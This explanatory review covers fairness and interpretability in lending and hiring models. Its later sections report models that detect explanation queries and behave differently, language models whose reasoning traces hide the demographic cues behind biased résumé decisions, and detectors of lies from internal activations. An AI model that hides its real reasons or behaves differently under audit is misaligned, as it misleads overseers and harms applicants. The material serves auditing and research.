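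*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public policy. It also didn't find that interpretable models were more explainable, which weakens the case for choosing a short model for its explainability.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. For example, a loan officer who can follow a readable model might notice that someone typed an extra zero into an applicant's debts. A test on clean historical records does not measure this benefit.

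### How merging applicants can cost both accuracy and equity

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) describe a model as a way of sorting people into cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the average outcome in that cell. In a simple model, each cell fixes some facts and leaves the others open, as in "low debts, any time in the job". The end points of a decision tree are cells of this kind, and so are the groups that remain when a lender drops some facts from its records.

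Suppose that a borrower's chance of repaying depends only on debts and time in the job, and that the lender's 10,000 applicants fall into four types:

| Debts | Time in job | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 90% | 5,700 | 200 |
| Low | Short | 70% | 2,400 | 300 |
| High | Long | 50% | 600 | 300 |
| High | Short | 30% | 300 | 200 |

A simple model that uses only debts has two cells. The 8,600 applicants with low debts score 84%, and the 1,400 with high debts score 43%. If the lender has money for 1,000 loans, it has to pick 1,000 of the low-debt applicants at random. On average, borrowers will repay 837 of those loans, and 58 of them will go to group B.

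Now the lender moves the 200 members of group B with low debts and a long time in the job into their own cell, which has a score of 90%. It lends to them first and picks the other 800 borrowers at random from the remaining 8,400 low-debt applicants. Borrowers now repay about 849 of the 1,000 loans, and group B receives about 229 of the 1,000. Both numbers rise because the 200 were better risks than their old cell's average and all belonged to group B. For any other number of loans, the three-cell model does at least as well on both measures.

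Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, on certain assumptions, every simple model can be improved in this way. If a cell merges different types from both groups, moving strong members of the disadvantaged group up or weak members of the advantaged group down improves the model. The case is harder when the model already separates the groups, so that each merged cell contains only one of them. Some member of the advantaged group must then have a higher score than a member of the disadvantaged group with identical facts, and moving one or both of them improves the model. Sometimes the better model has to move only some people of one type, so identical applicants receive different scores.

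Their second result is that merging gives a lender a reason to use group membership. In the table, membership has no effect on repayment once the lender knows both facts. But among all applicants with low debts, 84% of group A repay and only 78% of group B do, because a smaller share of group B have been in their jobs for long. A lender that sees only debts can therefore reduce defaults by ranking group B lower. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with US policies that stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks to job applicants grew after such policies took effect, and one interpretation is that employers used race in place of the missing information.

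The theorem about improving simple models depends on several assumptions:

- Group membership makes no difference to the outcome once all the facts are known.
- The advantaged group's share rises steadily with quality. In the table, group A has 1.5 members for each member of group B in the worst type, then 2, 8 and 28.5 in the best.
- Every type occurs in both groups, and no two types or sets of types have the same average outcome by coincidence.
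- Accuracy means the average quality of the people selected, and equity means the disadvantaged group's share of them.

A lower average outcome for the disadvantaged group doesn't guarantee that a simple model can be improved. Kleinberg and Mullainathan constructed a case in which the disadvantaged group averaged 0.174 and the other group 0.182, but the disadvantaged group had more members of the best type. In that case, they found a simple model that could not be improved. They left open whether the theorem extends to linear models, which add up weighted facts.

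In practice, the most important limit is that the better model may have to use group membership. The lender's three-cell model promotes 200 people in group B but leaves 5,700 people in group A with the same facts in the general pool. US law on disparate treatment forbids this. If the lender uses both facts and ignores group, it makes all 1,000 loans to people with low debts and a long time in the job, and borrowers repay 900 of them. The extra fact improves accuracy here, but it cuts the number of loans to group B from 58 under the simple model to 34.

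In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2021), Agarwal proved a similar theorem for classifiers, models that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues overstated these results in *SoK* (2023), the preprint of their survey, by calling simplicity "fundamentally inconsistent" with statistical notions of fairness. In the published version, they wrote only that it "can be inconsistent" with them, which fits the theorems' assumptions better.

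### What experiments have measured

Jabbari and colleagues (2020) varied the number of features a model could use and measured the effect on demographic parity and equal opportunity in synthetic and real data. According to Ferry and colleagues, the effect depended mainly on how strongly the protected attribute was correlated with the outcome and the other features. If the attribute was even moderately correlated with the outcome, adding it made the model much less fair. So a model with fewer features can be fairer if it leaves out the protected attribute.

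Jo and colleagues measured how much accuracy a fair model loses when it must also be readable. Their program searches all decision trees up to a given depth for the one that makes the most correct decisions while keeping the gap between groups within a cap. They trained trees of depth 1 to 3 on the COMPAS, income and German credit data, with caps from 1 to 55 percentage points, and tested them on new people. They compared the trees with more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks, that used other fairness methods.

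When the gap between groups was the same, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the small trees. For the lender, that would mean 420 more correct decisions per 10,000 applicants. On the COMPAS data, a neural network beat trees of depth 2 by about 3 points, and on the German data a random forest beat them by about 6.

These averages cover only the gaps that both kinds of model reached. The trees often came close to full parity and the complex models rarely did, but only the trees had a hard cap on the gap, so this doesn't show that small models are fairer. The 4.2-point difference also reflects more than readability, because it compares the trees with whichever complex model did best, and because many of the depth-3 searches reached their three-hour limit before finding the best tree.

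*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) examines what becomes impossible when a model's size is limited. It studies scoring systems, in which a person adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. One example predicts that a credit card customer with more than 10 points will default. A late payment in each of two particular months adds 5 points, and being female adds 2. A woman who paid late in both months therefore has 12 points and is predicted to default, while an otherwise identical man has 10 and is not.

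Their program first finds the most accurate model of a given type. It then finds the smallest and largest gaps between groups among all models that stay within a size limit and lose no more than a set amount of accuracy. That amount is a percentage of the best model's advantage in accuracy over always predicting the most common outcome. If the lender's best scoring system were 85% accurate, compared with 78% for approving everyone, a 10% tolerance would allow accuracy to fall to 84.3%.

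The table gives their results on the credit card data at a 10% tolerance. The gap is the share of men predicted to default minus the share of women, in percentage points, averaged over five training samples of 500 people.

| Type of model | Size limit | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 15 weights | −21.5 | +12.0 |
| Scoring system | 9 weights | −12.4 | −0.9 |
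| Decision diagram | 7 nodes | −31.0 | +22.9 |
| Decision diagram | 4 nodes | −29.2 | +20.2 |

With 15 weights, a developer could choose a scoring system that favoured either sex or neither. When the systems were limited to nine weights, even the highest gap averaged −0.9 points, a slight disadvantage for women. Langlade and colleagues overstate this result when they call such a disadvantage "certifiably inevitable". The average has a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so in at least one sample some nine-weight system predicted default more often for men.

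On the COMPAS data, at a 20% tolerance, scoring systems with five weights labelled black defendants likely to reoffend at least 18.7 percentage points more often than other defendants, on average. Which group a system favoured could also depend on the measure of fairness. On the income data, every scoring system with fewer than 20 weights favoured men on demographic parity at the same tolerance, but some favoured women on equal opportunity.

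Decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin, allowed gaps in both directions at every size tested, so the unfairness of the short scoring systems comes partly from the type of model. But each node in a diagram computes a weighted sum of many inputs, so one with four nodes can be harder to read than a scoring system with nine weights.

A readable model loses accuracy or fairness if it has no room for facts that would identify applicants likely to repay, especially in the disadvantaged group. This varies by dataset, so the lender has to measure the loss on its own data. It could train a readable model and a flexible one under the same cap on the gap between groups, then compare them on several samples of new applicants. If the difference between the models is no larger than the variation between samples, the lender has little reason to prefer the flexible one. If it is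 larger, the lender should also check which group bears the extra errors.

### Fairness methods that make a model harder to read

Some methods for making a model fairer change its inputs. One that Jo and colleagues tested removes the correlation between each input and the protected attribute. Suppose average debts are 10,000 dollars in group A and 20,000 in group B, and the overall average is 11,000. To remove the correlation completely, the method subtracts 9,000 from everyone's debts in group B and adds 1,000 to everyone's in group A. An applicant who owes 27,000 then counts as owing 18,000 if she is in group B and 28,000 if she is in group A. A rule that refuses anyone with adjusted debts above 25,000 is still short, but she can no longer check it against her bank statement.

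Other methods adjust the outputs, for example through separate cut-offs or random approvals. An applicant may then get a loan that should be refused under the rules. Ferry and colleagues list both problems, citing Wang and colleagues' work on recidivism.

Some fairness methods avoid this drawback. Capping the gap during training still produces an ordinary tree, and so does changing the decision at some of a finished tree's end points. The main difficulty with the first approach is computing time, since the number of possible trees or rule lists grows very quickly with their size. Ferry and colleagues speed up the search for the best fair rule list by discarding all completions of a partial list at once if none could be both accurate enough and fair enough.

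Fairness constraints may also make models smaller. Ferry and colleagues cite an observation that these constraints can reduce overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training records. A model without those patterns may need fewer rules. The evidence for this is weaker than the measurements of the opposite effect, so a developer should not count on it.

### Readable decisions for only some people

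A lender could also compromise with a hybrid interpretable model, which uses short rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) points out that one group may get most of the readable decisions. Suppose the lender approves everyone with low debts and a long time in the job by rule, and sends all other applicants to a neural network. In the table of four types, the rule covers 63% of group A and 20% of group B. The paper calls this difference of 43 percentage points the interpretability coverage disparity. It is zero if the rules cover everyone or no one.

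Tests of four ways of building hybrid models on three standard datasets showed substantial disparities when both parts of the model handled many cases. Equally accurate models also sometimes sent the same person to different parts, so whether that person got a readable decision could be arbitrary. For methods that search for the best set of rules, adding a cap on the disparity reduced it significantly with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. In several settings, the cap also narrowed the gaps in the decisions themselves.

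## Whether explanations expose discrimination or hide it

A lender that relies on a neural network uses a black box for every applicant, whereas a hybrid model uses one only for some. The lender can still explain its decisions afterwards, and an auditor can sometimes find discrimination by reading the explanations. But the lender often produces the explanations itself, and even an honest explanation can misrepresent how the model treats a group.

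### Tracing a gap to its inputs

A feature attribution usually explains one person's score. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to explain a gap between groups. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. They treated the model's inputs as the players and the gap as the earnings to divide.

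Suppose the lender's model used only debts and postcode, and approved 78% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 18 points. A program replaces one or both inputs with values from randomly chosen applicants and measures the gap again. Replacing both reduces the gap to zero, because decisions no longer depend on who is applying. Suppose the gap is 6 points when only the debts are real and 10 when only the postcode is real. Restoring the real debts then adds 6 points if the program restores them first and 8 if it restores them second, an average of 7. Restoring the real postcode adds 10 or 12, an average of 11. The two averages add up to the full 18 points.

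The result suggests that the postcode acts as a proxy for group membership. The lender can divide the model's accuracy among its inputs in the same way and check whether the postcode improves predictions enough to justify its effect on group B. Begley and colleagues did this with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input, but it also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women.

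The same experiments showed that explanations can mislead auditors. Dimanov and colleagues had shown that a developer can retrain a model so that explanations give a protected attribute little weight, while its predictions barely change. Begley and colleagues retrained a model this way, with sex as the protected attribute. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of people, and the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The contribution of sex dropped to zero, but the contributions of marital status and household relationship rose. An auditor who checked only the contribution of sex would have cleared the model. The contributions still added up to the full gap, so shifting weight between inputs could not hide its size. However, an auditor can measure the gap more simply by counting favourable decisions in each group. The explanation adds an account of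 where the gap comes from.

How much each input contributes to the gap is less certain than the size of the total gap. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) developed a statistical test of whether an input contributes differently to the outcomes of two groups, and applied it to the same census data with five rules for dividing credit among the inputs. Under most of the rules, age and working hours penalised women and marital status penalised men. In Begley and colleagues' model, however, marital status was a major source of the gap in men's favour. The two papers used different models and methods, so both results may be correct, but a company that acted on one might do the opposite of what the other suggests.

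Whether a feature raises or lowers each group's acceptance rate matters when choosing a remedy. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give the example of income raising the rate for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing income's role would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status helped men and hurt women, reducing its role would instead raise women's acceptance rate.

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of such methods, warns that dividing a gap among inputs ignores possible causal links between them. If high rents in some postcodes push people into debt, part of the 7 points credited to debts comes from where people live. Dropping the postcode from the model would not remove that part.

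### Fair-looking accounts of unfair models

A model's owner can also hide discrimination without retraining the model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to promoting the false impression that a model is fair. One way is to explain an unfair black box with a simpler model that imitates most of its decisions but has a smaller gap between groups.

An imitation of the lender's model that changed only 180 refusals in group B to approvals would have no gap, yet it would still agree with the model on 98.2% of applicants. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation accurately reflects the model's gap when the disadvantaged group is small.

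Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on census income data, where their black-box model had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a rule list that agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions and had a gap of 5.8 points. On data about reoffending, they cut the apparent gap from 17 points to 8, but the rule list agreed with only 74.8% of decisions. Hiding the gap was easier when they explained refusals one at a time. For each of the 2,634 refused women they examined in the income data, they found a rule list that gave the same decision and showed no gap among people similar to her.

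*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) concluded that fairwashed explanations would be difficult to detect in practice. It found that they can also justify later unfair decisions, and even those of other black-box models. There had been some hope of catching them on new cases, because their agreement with the model tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group whose decisions the owner was explaining.

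Model owners can also manipulate the explanations. Methods such as SHAP and LIME, which fits a small linear model around one applicant, query the black box with artificial applicants. Ferry and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can detect these artificial cases and treat them differently from real ones. The explanation then reflects the harmless predictions for artificial applicants, while real applicants get discriminatory ones.

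A counterfactual explanation can mislead even if everything it says is true. When any of several changes would have reversed a loan refusal, the lender can choose which to mention. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that this choice makes it easy to leave out sensitive attributes.

An auditor can check for fairwashing by comparing how often an explanation model agrees with the black box in each group. In the lender's case, agreement would be 100% in group A and only 82% in group B. The cherry-picking paper mentions this test but notes that any imperfect imitation will agree more often for some groups than for others, and that nobody can eliminate fairwashing in general. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' attack and tested three measures of explanation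 quality. One of them, AXE, always gave the correct explanations a better score than the manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but it covers one kind of attack, and an owner who knew about the measure could try to design around it.

A readable model removes much of the risk that an explanation will hide discrimination, and Rudin argues that people can detect and debate bias more easily in such a model. An auditor would still have to check that the lender actually uses the published rules, and whether any of those rules rely on proxies for protected traits.

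### Fair models that look unfair

The opposite error also occurs. Ferry and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations of a fair model's decisions seemed to rely on sensitive features.

Begley and colleagues' results suggest one way this can happen. They corrected their census model so that it came close to demographic parity, then divided the remaining gap among its inputs. Marital status and other inputs still pushed the groups apart, but sex and household relationship almost exactly cancelled their effect, so the model had become fairer by using sex. An attribution for one woman could show that her sex had changed her score, which would look like discrimination to anyone who didn't know that it offset the effect of other inputs. In lending, using sex this way might also breach US law on disparate treatment.

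Explanations that imitate a model only for people similar to one applicant can go wrong in a different way. Jessica Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, whose work Ferry and colleagues summarise, measured the fairness of such an imitation on artificial people resembling the applicant and found that it can differ from the fairness of the original model. Their test covers only demographic parity, because equal opportunity requires knowing who would repay, and artificial people have no repayment records.

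### Worse explanations and costlier advice for some groups

Explanations can serve some groups worse than others even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose the lender explains its network with a simpler model that imitates it and agrees with 95% of its decisions. That average could hide agreement of 96% in group A and 86% in group B. A person in group B would be more than three times as likely as a person in group A to get an explanation that doesn't match the network's decision about her.

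Experiments have found that the quality of explanations can differ between groups. According to Ferry and colleagues, Jessica Dai and her co-authors compared explanations on qualities such as faithfulness to the model and stability when the input changes slightly. Minority groups often got worse explanations, but this depended on the type of model and the explanation method. Balagopalan and colleagues found that faithfulness varied significantly between groups in applications from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. Methods that make explanations more robust reduced the differences, and the researchers urged developers to tell users about any that remained.

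In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) suggest that a shortage of data is partly responsible. With few training records from a minority, approximations of the model around members of that minority are less reliable. The survey also cites Begley and colleagues for a finding that explanations were less faithful for minority patients, but their paper used data on income and reoffending and did not compare explanation quality between groups. The studies that Ferry and colleagues describe are better evidence.

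Even accurate explanations can be harder for some people to act on than for others. Researchers call the effort needed to follow a counterfactual explanation the cost of recourse. Suppose the lender tells two refused applicants to cut their debts by 6,000 dollars. That is a tenth of yearly income for an applicant who earns 60,000 dollars and a fifth for one who earns 30,000. If group B has lower incomes, its members will on average face a higher cost of recourse even when the amounts are equal.

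Ferry and colleagues cite several studies in which advice took more effort for some groups to follow than for others, and methods that equalise the effort. A lender that uses one of these methods has to decide how to measure effort, because equalising dollar amounts gives different results from equalising shares of income. An audit that finds equal effort can still miss discrimination. Slack and colleagues trained models whose advice looked equally demanding across groups, but which gave a favoured group easier advice after a tiny change to its members' inputs. Explanations can also expose more private information about minorities than about others.

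### Language models that screen job applicants

If a language model reasons about an applicant in writing before it decides, an auditor can search the reasoning trace for references to race or sex, though this may not make the audit simple.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this idea on hiring. They gave language models 111 real résumés from people in information technology and varied the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models decided whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

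The instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero when there was little other context. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and the gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points. With a description of Meta taken from its careers page, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

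Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description mentions people from all backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks removed all the language about diversity and retested the commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning traces for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but the traces contained only neutral-sounding reasons and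 did not mention the signal.

### Editing a model's internal numbers

Because instructions and traces had both failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers in each of its layers. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find the average list for each of two groups, such as Black and white candidates. The difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies and scaled to length one, gives a direction u that tracks race. The point halfway between the groups' average positions along this direction is b. Whenever the model processes a résumé, the method replaces each list v with

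v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. Suppose white candidates average 1 on this scale and Black candidates average 3, so b is 2. A list at 2.8 moves down by 0.8, and a list at 1.1 moves up by 0.9. Both end at 2, so the model can no longer tell them apart along that direction. The method does the same for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps to under one point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumés gave no names. In one test, the models favoured candidates in alumni networks of historically Black colleges (Howard or Morehouse) over those in networks of predominantly white universities (Georgetown or Emory). Editing the race direction greatly reduced this gap, even though the direction came from examples unrelated to colleges. This is evidence that the models had been inferring race, not merely favouring certain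 colleges.

The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by less than half a percentage point for Mistral Small and Gemma-2, by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma-3 model and by 3.7 for the smaller one. More importantly, Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, and an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet normally cannot change its internal numbers. They also tested only two races and two genders, without detailed job descriptions.

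### Whether reasoning traces are faithful

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can justify biased answers without revealing their cause. Chua and Evans reported in 2025 that models trained specifically to reason can be more faithful, so Karvonen and Marks examined one such model, Claude 4 Sonnet, separately. Its 63 reversed decisions show that this training does not guarantee faithfulness.

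Karvonen and Marks suggest that the task matters. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem, so the steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. It can judge a résumé without them and then write something plausible. If this is right, traces are least useful for exactly the kind of routine decision about people in which discrimination is a concern. Their tests cover models released up to mid-2025 and do not settle how later ones behave. (Traces can also contain personal data, which creates a separate problem for anyone who stores or publishes them.)

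Researchers have more recently tried to detect dishonest answers from a model's internal numbers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small detectors on honest replies and instructed lies from four open language models. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors given only the text scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the language model. Adding internal numbers from the layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average. But when the detectors were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, the score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. A model's unmentioned preference for one race differs from an instructed lie, so these detectors might miss it too.

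### Anonymised résumés and requests for reasons

An employer might instead remove names before a model sees the résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough in Singapore. They generated a neutral résumé for each of 100 real job descriptions, then created versions with added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, which gave 4,000 résumés plus the 100 originals. Qualifications stayed the same, and none of the jobs required a particular language.

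The models could easily infer the candidates' intended ethnicity and gender. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity, and 0.13 without the candidates' languages. Gender was harder to hide because several inputs revealed it. The score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with volunteering and hobbies as well.

Tan and colleagues then tested 18 models in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between a résumé with added details and the neutral original, so each group should win half the time. In the scoring test, a model rated all 41 résumés for a job from 1 to 100, and all should have received the same score. Across both tests, résumés that suggested a Chinese or white man did best, while those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman tended to do worst. When résumés differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese version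 won most often in all four models tested.

They ran each test with and without asking the models to write two or three sentences of explanation before answering. The table shows averages across the models, and zero is ideal. "Gap between groups" is the difference between the best and worst groups' success rates. "Distance from ideal" compares the average success rate with 50% wins or a tie for the top score.

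| Test and measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, gap between groups | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Direct comparison, distance from ideal | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| Scoring, gap between groups | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| Scoring, distance from ideal | 0.702 | 0.759 |

All four averages got slightly worse with explanations, but some models improved, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was statistically significant. The results therefore show that asking for reasons is not a reliable remedy, though they don't establish that it makes discrimination worse. The large distance in the scoring test should also be interpreted cautiously, because a résumé that scores one point below the top counts as a failure, whichever group it suggests.

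*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports similar results for older models, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, from a 2024 thesis. Asking for reasons did not consistently reduce gender bias, but it made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so asking for an explanation can change the decision.

These studies differ on who benefits. Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for Black and female candidates, while Gerszberg and colleagues found that models hired women more often but mostly recommended paying them less. Tan and colleagues found an advantage for Chinese and white men, but they used artificial résumés based on deliberate stereotypes, and an activity such as a robotics club might signal a useful skill as well as a gender. An employer cannot tell from these results which groups its own system favours, and has to test it with its own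 prompts and jobs.

### How explanations change judgements of fairness

Explanations can make a decision seem fair whether or not it is, and an explanation may be the only part of the process that a refused applicant sees. This matters because people accept unfavourable decisions more willingly when they believe the process was fair, a finding from social psychology that Popoola and Sheppard trace to the 1970s.

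People have views about which inputs are legitimate, but the way a model is explained also affects how fair they think it is. Members of the public whom Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked about criminal risk scores distinguished inputs that reflect criminal behaviour from those that merely correlate with group membership. Ferry and colleagues report that in an experiment by Dodge and colleagues, both the method and the form of the explanation affected how fair a model seemed. According to Popoola and Sheppard, Lünich and Keller found that students considered simple decision-tree explanations fairer than complex ones, even when the decisions were equally biased.

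Other experiments misled people on purpose. Pruthi and colleagues trained language-processing models to show little "attention" (the weight a model visibly gives each word) to gendered words while still using those words in their predictions. In a user study, this led people to think a biased model was fair. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations could also increase people's trust in a black-box model. A company that chose the explanations applicants rated as fairest would therefore risk choosing reassuring explanations over accurate ones.

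### What an auditor can learn from observation

Popoola and Sheppard make a stronger claim about the limits of auditing. They argue that nobody can establish the fairness of explanations from observed data without making causal assumptions. In their definition, people who match on all relevant features should receive the same distribution of explanations whatever their group:

P(E | X = x, G = A) = P(E | X = x, G = B),

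where E is the explanation and X contains the relevant features. The definition covers cases that a count of approvals would miss. For instance, two applicants with identical finances might both get loans, while the explanations show the model penalising one more heavily for her debts. Popoola and Sheppard say that checking the condition requires causal assumptions because each real person belongs to only one group, so nobody observes the explanation she would have received in the other.

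The formula as written does not require this, because it compares different people who share the same features. If the lender has enough applicants in both groups with the same debts, income and time in the job, it can compare their explanations directly. It can also enter one applicant's details twice and change only her group, much as Karvonen and Marks changed names. This needs no theory about society because it is an experiment on the model.

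Causal assumptions become necessary when we ask instead what would have happened to this applicant if she had belonged to the other group all her life, because her debts and postcode might then have been different too. Causal assumptions can also matter in deciding which features are relevant, because the definition excludes proxies. Begley and colleagues' retrained model ignored sex but relied on marital status. The model can pass if marital status counts as relevant but will probably fail if marital status counts as a proxy, and the data alone cannot show which of these it is.

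The survey also argues formally that, for any explanation method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, some fair model and some unfair model produce identical explanations. The proof sketch uses a model that behaves fairly when the explanation method queries it and unfairly in real use. Better causal knowledge would not solve this problem, because it is one of deception. The argument also conflicts with the survey's own definition, which is applied to the explanations themselves. If two models give every applicant identical explanations, both must pass or both must fail. The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that fair-looking explanations cannot prove that a model is fair.

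Goyal and colleagues' experiments help separate the difficulty of measuring discrimination from the difficulty of detecting deception. They trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and estimated the gap between two groups in each. Giving the estimating program more of a model's outputs reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the program was large enough, while giving it access to the model's internal numbers reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points. Auditors therefore need little more than the outputs when a model isn't built to deceive them.

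They then simulated an owner who sometimes returned the model's answer for a different person. A detector given only the final answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many answers it was given. Access to the models' scores and internal layers raised its result from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average, which is still far from reliable. The models were tiny, with five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to a real lender. But the problem would arise in any audit where the owner supplies the answers. An auditor could reduce it by collecting real applicants' decision letters and checking them against what the lender reports.

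## How explanations reveal personal data

Anything the lender shows an auditor can also help an attacker. An outsider who sees only that the lender refused an applicant learns one fact about the model. If the lender also explains that her debts lowered her score by 17 points and that it would have approved her if she had owed 6,000 dollars less, the outsider learns much more, and some of it may concern other people.

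Past borrowers may not want anyone to know that their records are in the training data, or what those records contain. The applicant's own explanation depends on her income and debts, so a stranger who obtains it may be able to work out both. A competitor with enough explanations can build a copy of the lender's model, an attack researchers call model extraction. This also harms borrowers if someone uses the copy to uncover information about their records.

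Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, screened 1,943 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found 57 that described a privacy risk of explanations or a protection against one. Attacks to learn whether a record was in the training set, attacks to learn what a record contains and attacks on the model itself were about equally common. No study had used explanations to infer a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women in it.

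### Measuring what an explanation adds

An attack that succeeds 70% of the time with an explanation is not very worrying if it succeeds 69% of the time without one. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, therefore define the leak as a difference:

added leakage = success with the output and the explanation − success with the output alone,

where the attacker has the same background knowledge and can send the same number of queries in both cases. They reviewed 25 attack studies and found that many changed something else at the same time, such as the attack method.

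Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 of the lender's past borrowers and 10,000 strangers, and flags 500 of the borrowers and 10 of the strangers as past borrowers. The attacker is right only 52% of the time overall, barely better than a coin toss, but 98% of the people flagged did borrow from the lender. Researchers now often report the share of training records an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 0.1% or 1% of other records. Here the attack catches 5% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

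### Why attributions differ for training records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how far the numbers in a feature attribution spread out. For attributions v₁ to vₙ with average μ, they calculated

Var(v) = (v₁ − μ)² + … + (vₙ − μ)².

If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. The attacker can find a suitable threshold by training a similar model on similar data, knowing which records were used.

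The variance of a record's attributions can reveal whether the record was in the training data. Training makes a model confident about its training records, which pushes the decision boundary (the dividing line between approval and refusal) away from them. Far from the boundary, a small change in debts barely changes the score, so attributions based on the slope of the score are all small and have low variance. New records are more often near the boundary, where the score is steeper.

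Logistic regression illustrates the size of the effect. It adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total to a score s between 0 and 1. The slope of the score for input i is wᵢ × s × (1 − s), where wᵢ is the input's weight. For an applicant who scores 0.97, s × (1 − s) is about 0.029, and for one who scores 0.70 it is 0.21. The second applicant's attributions are all about 7.2 times as large, so their variance is about 52 times as large.

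In this simple model the variance depends only on the score, so an attacker who already sees the score gains nothing from the variance. Shokri and colleagues similarly found no sign that explanations of neural networks added information when the attacker knew how large the model's error on a record was. Attributions therefore matter most when a company reports its decisions and reasons but not the scores.

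They ran the attack on six datasets, with training records making up half of each test, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It succeeded on shopping histories with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on photographs, and it did no better than guessing on US census incomes and the records of diabetic patients, which have far fewer features. The failures on these last two fit the explanation above. The census model was 85% accurate on both training records and new ones, so it was no more confident on training records in a way an attacker could detect. The diabetes model's accuracies were nearly as close, at 64% and 61%, while the Texas hospital model was 98% accurate on its training records and 52% on new ones. In tests on artificial data with up to about 100 features, the size of a record's attributions was almost unrelated to whether the record was in the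 training data. A lender that uses a few dozen facts about each applicant is closer to the census case.

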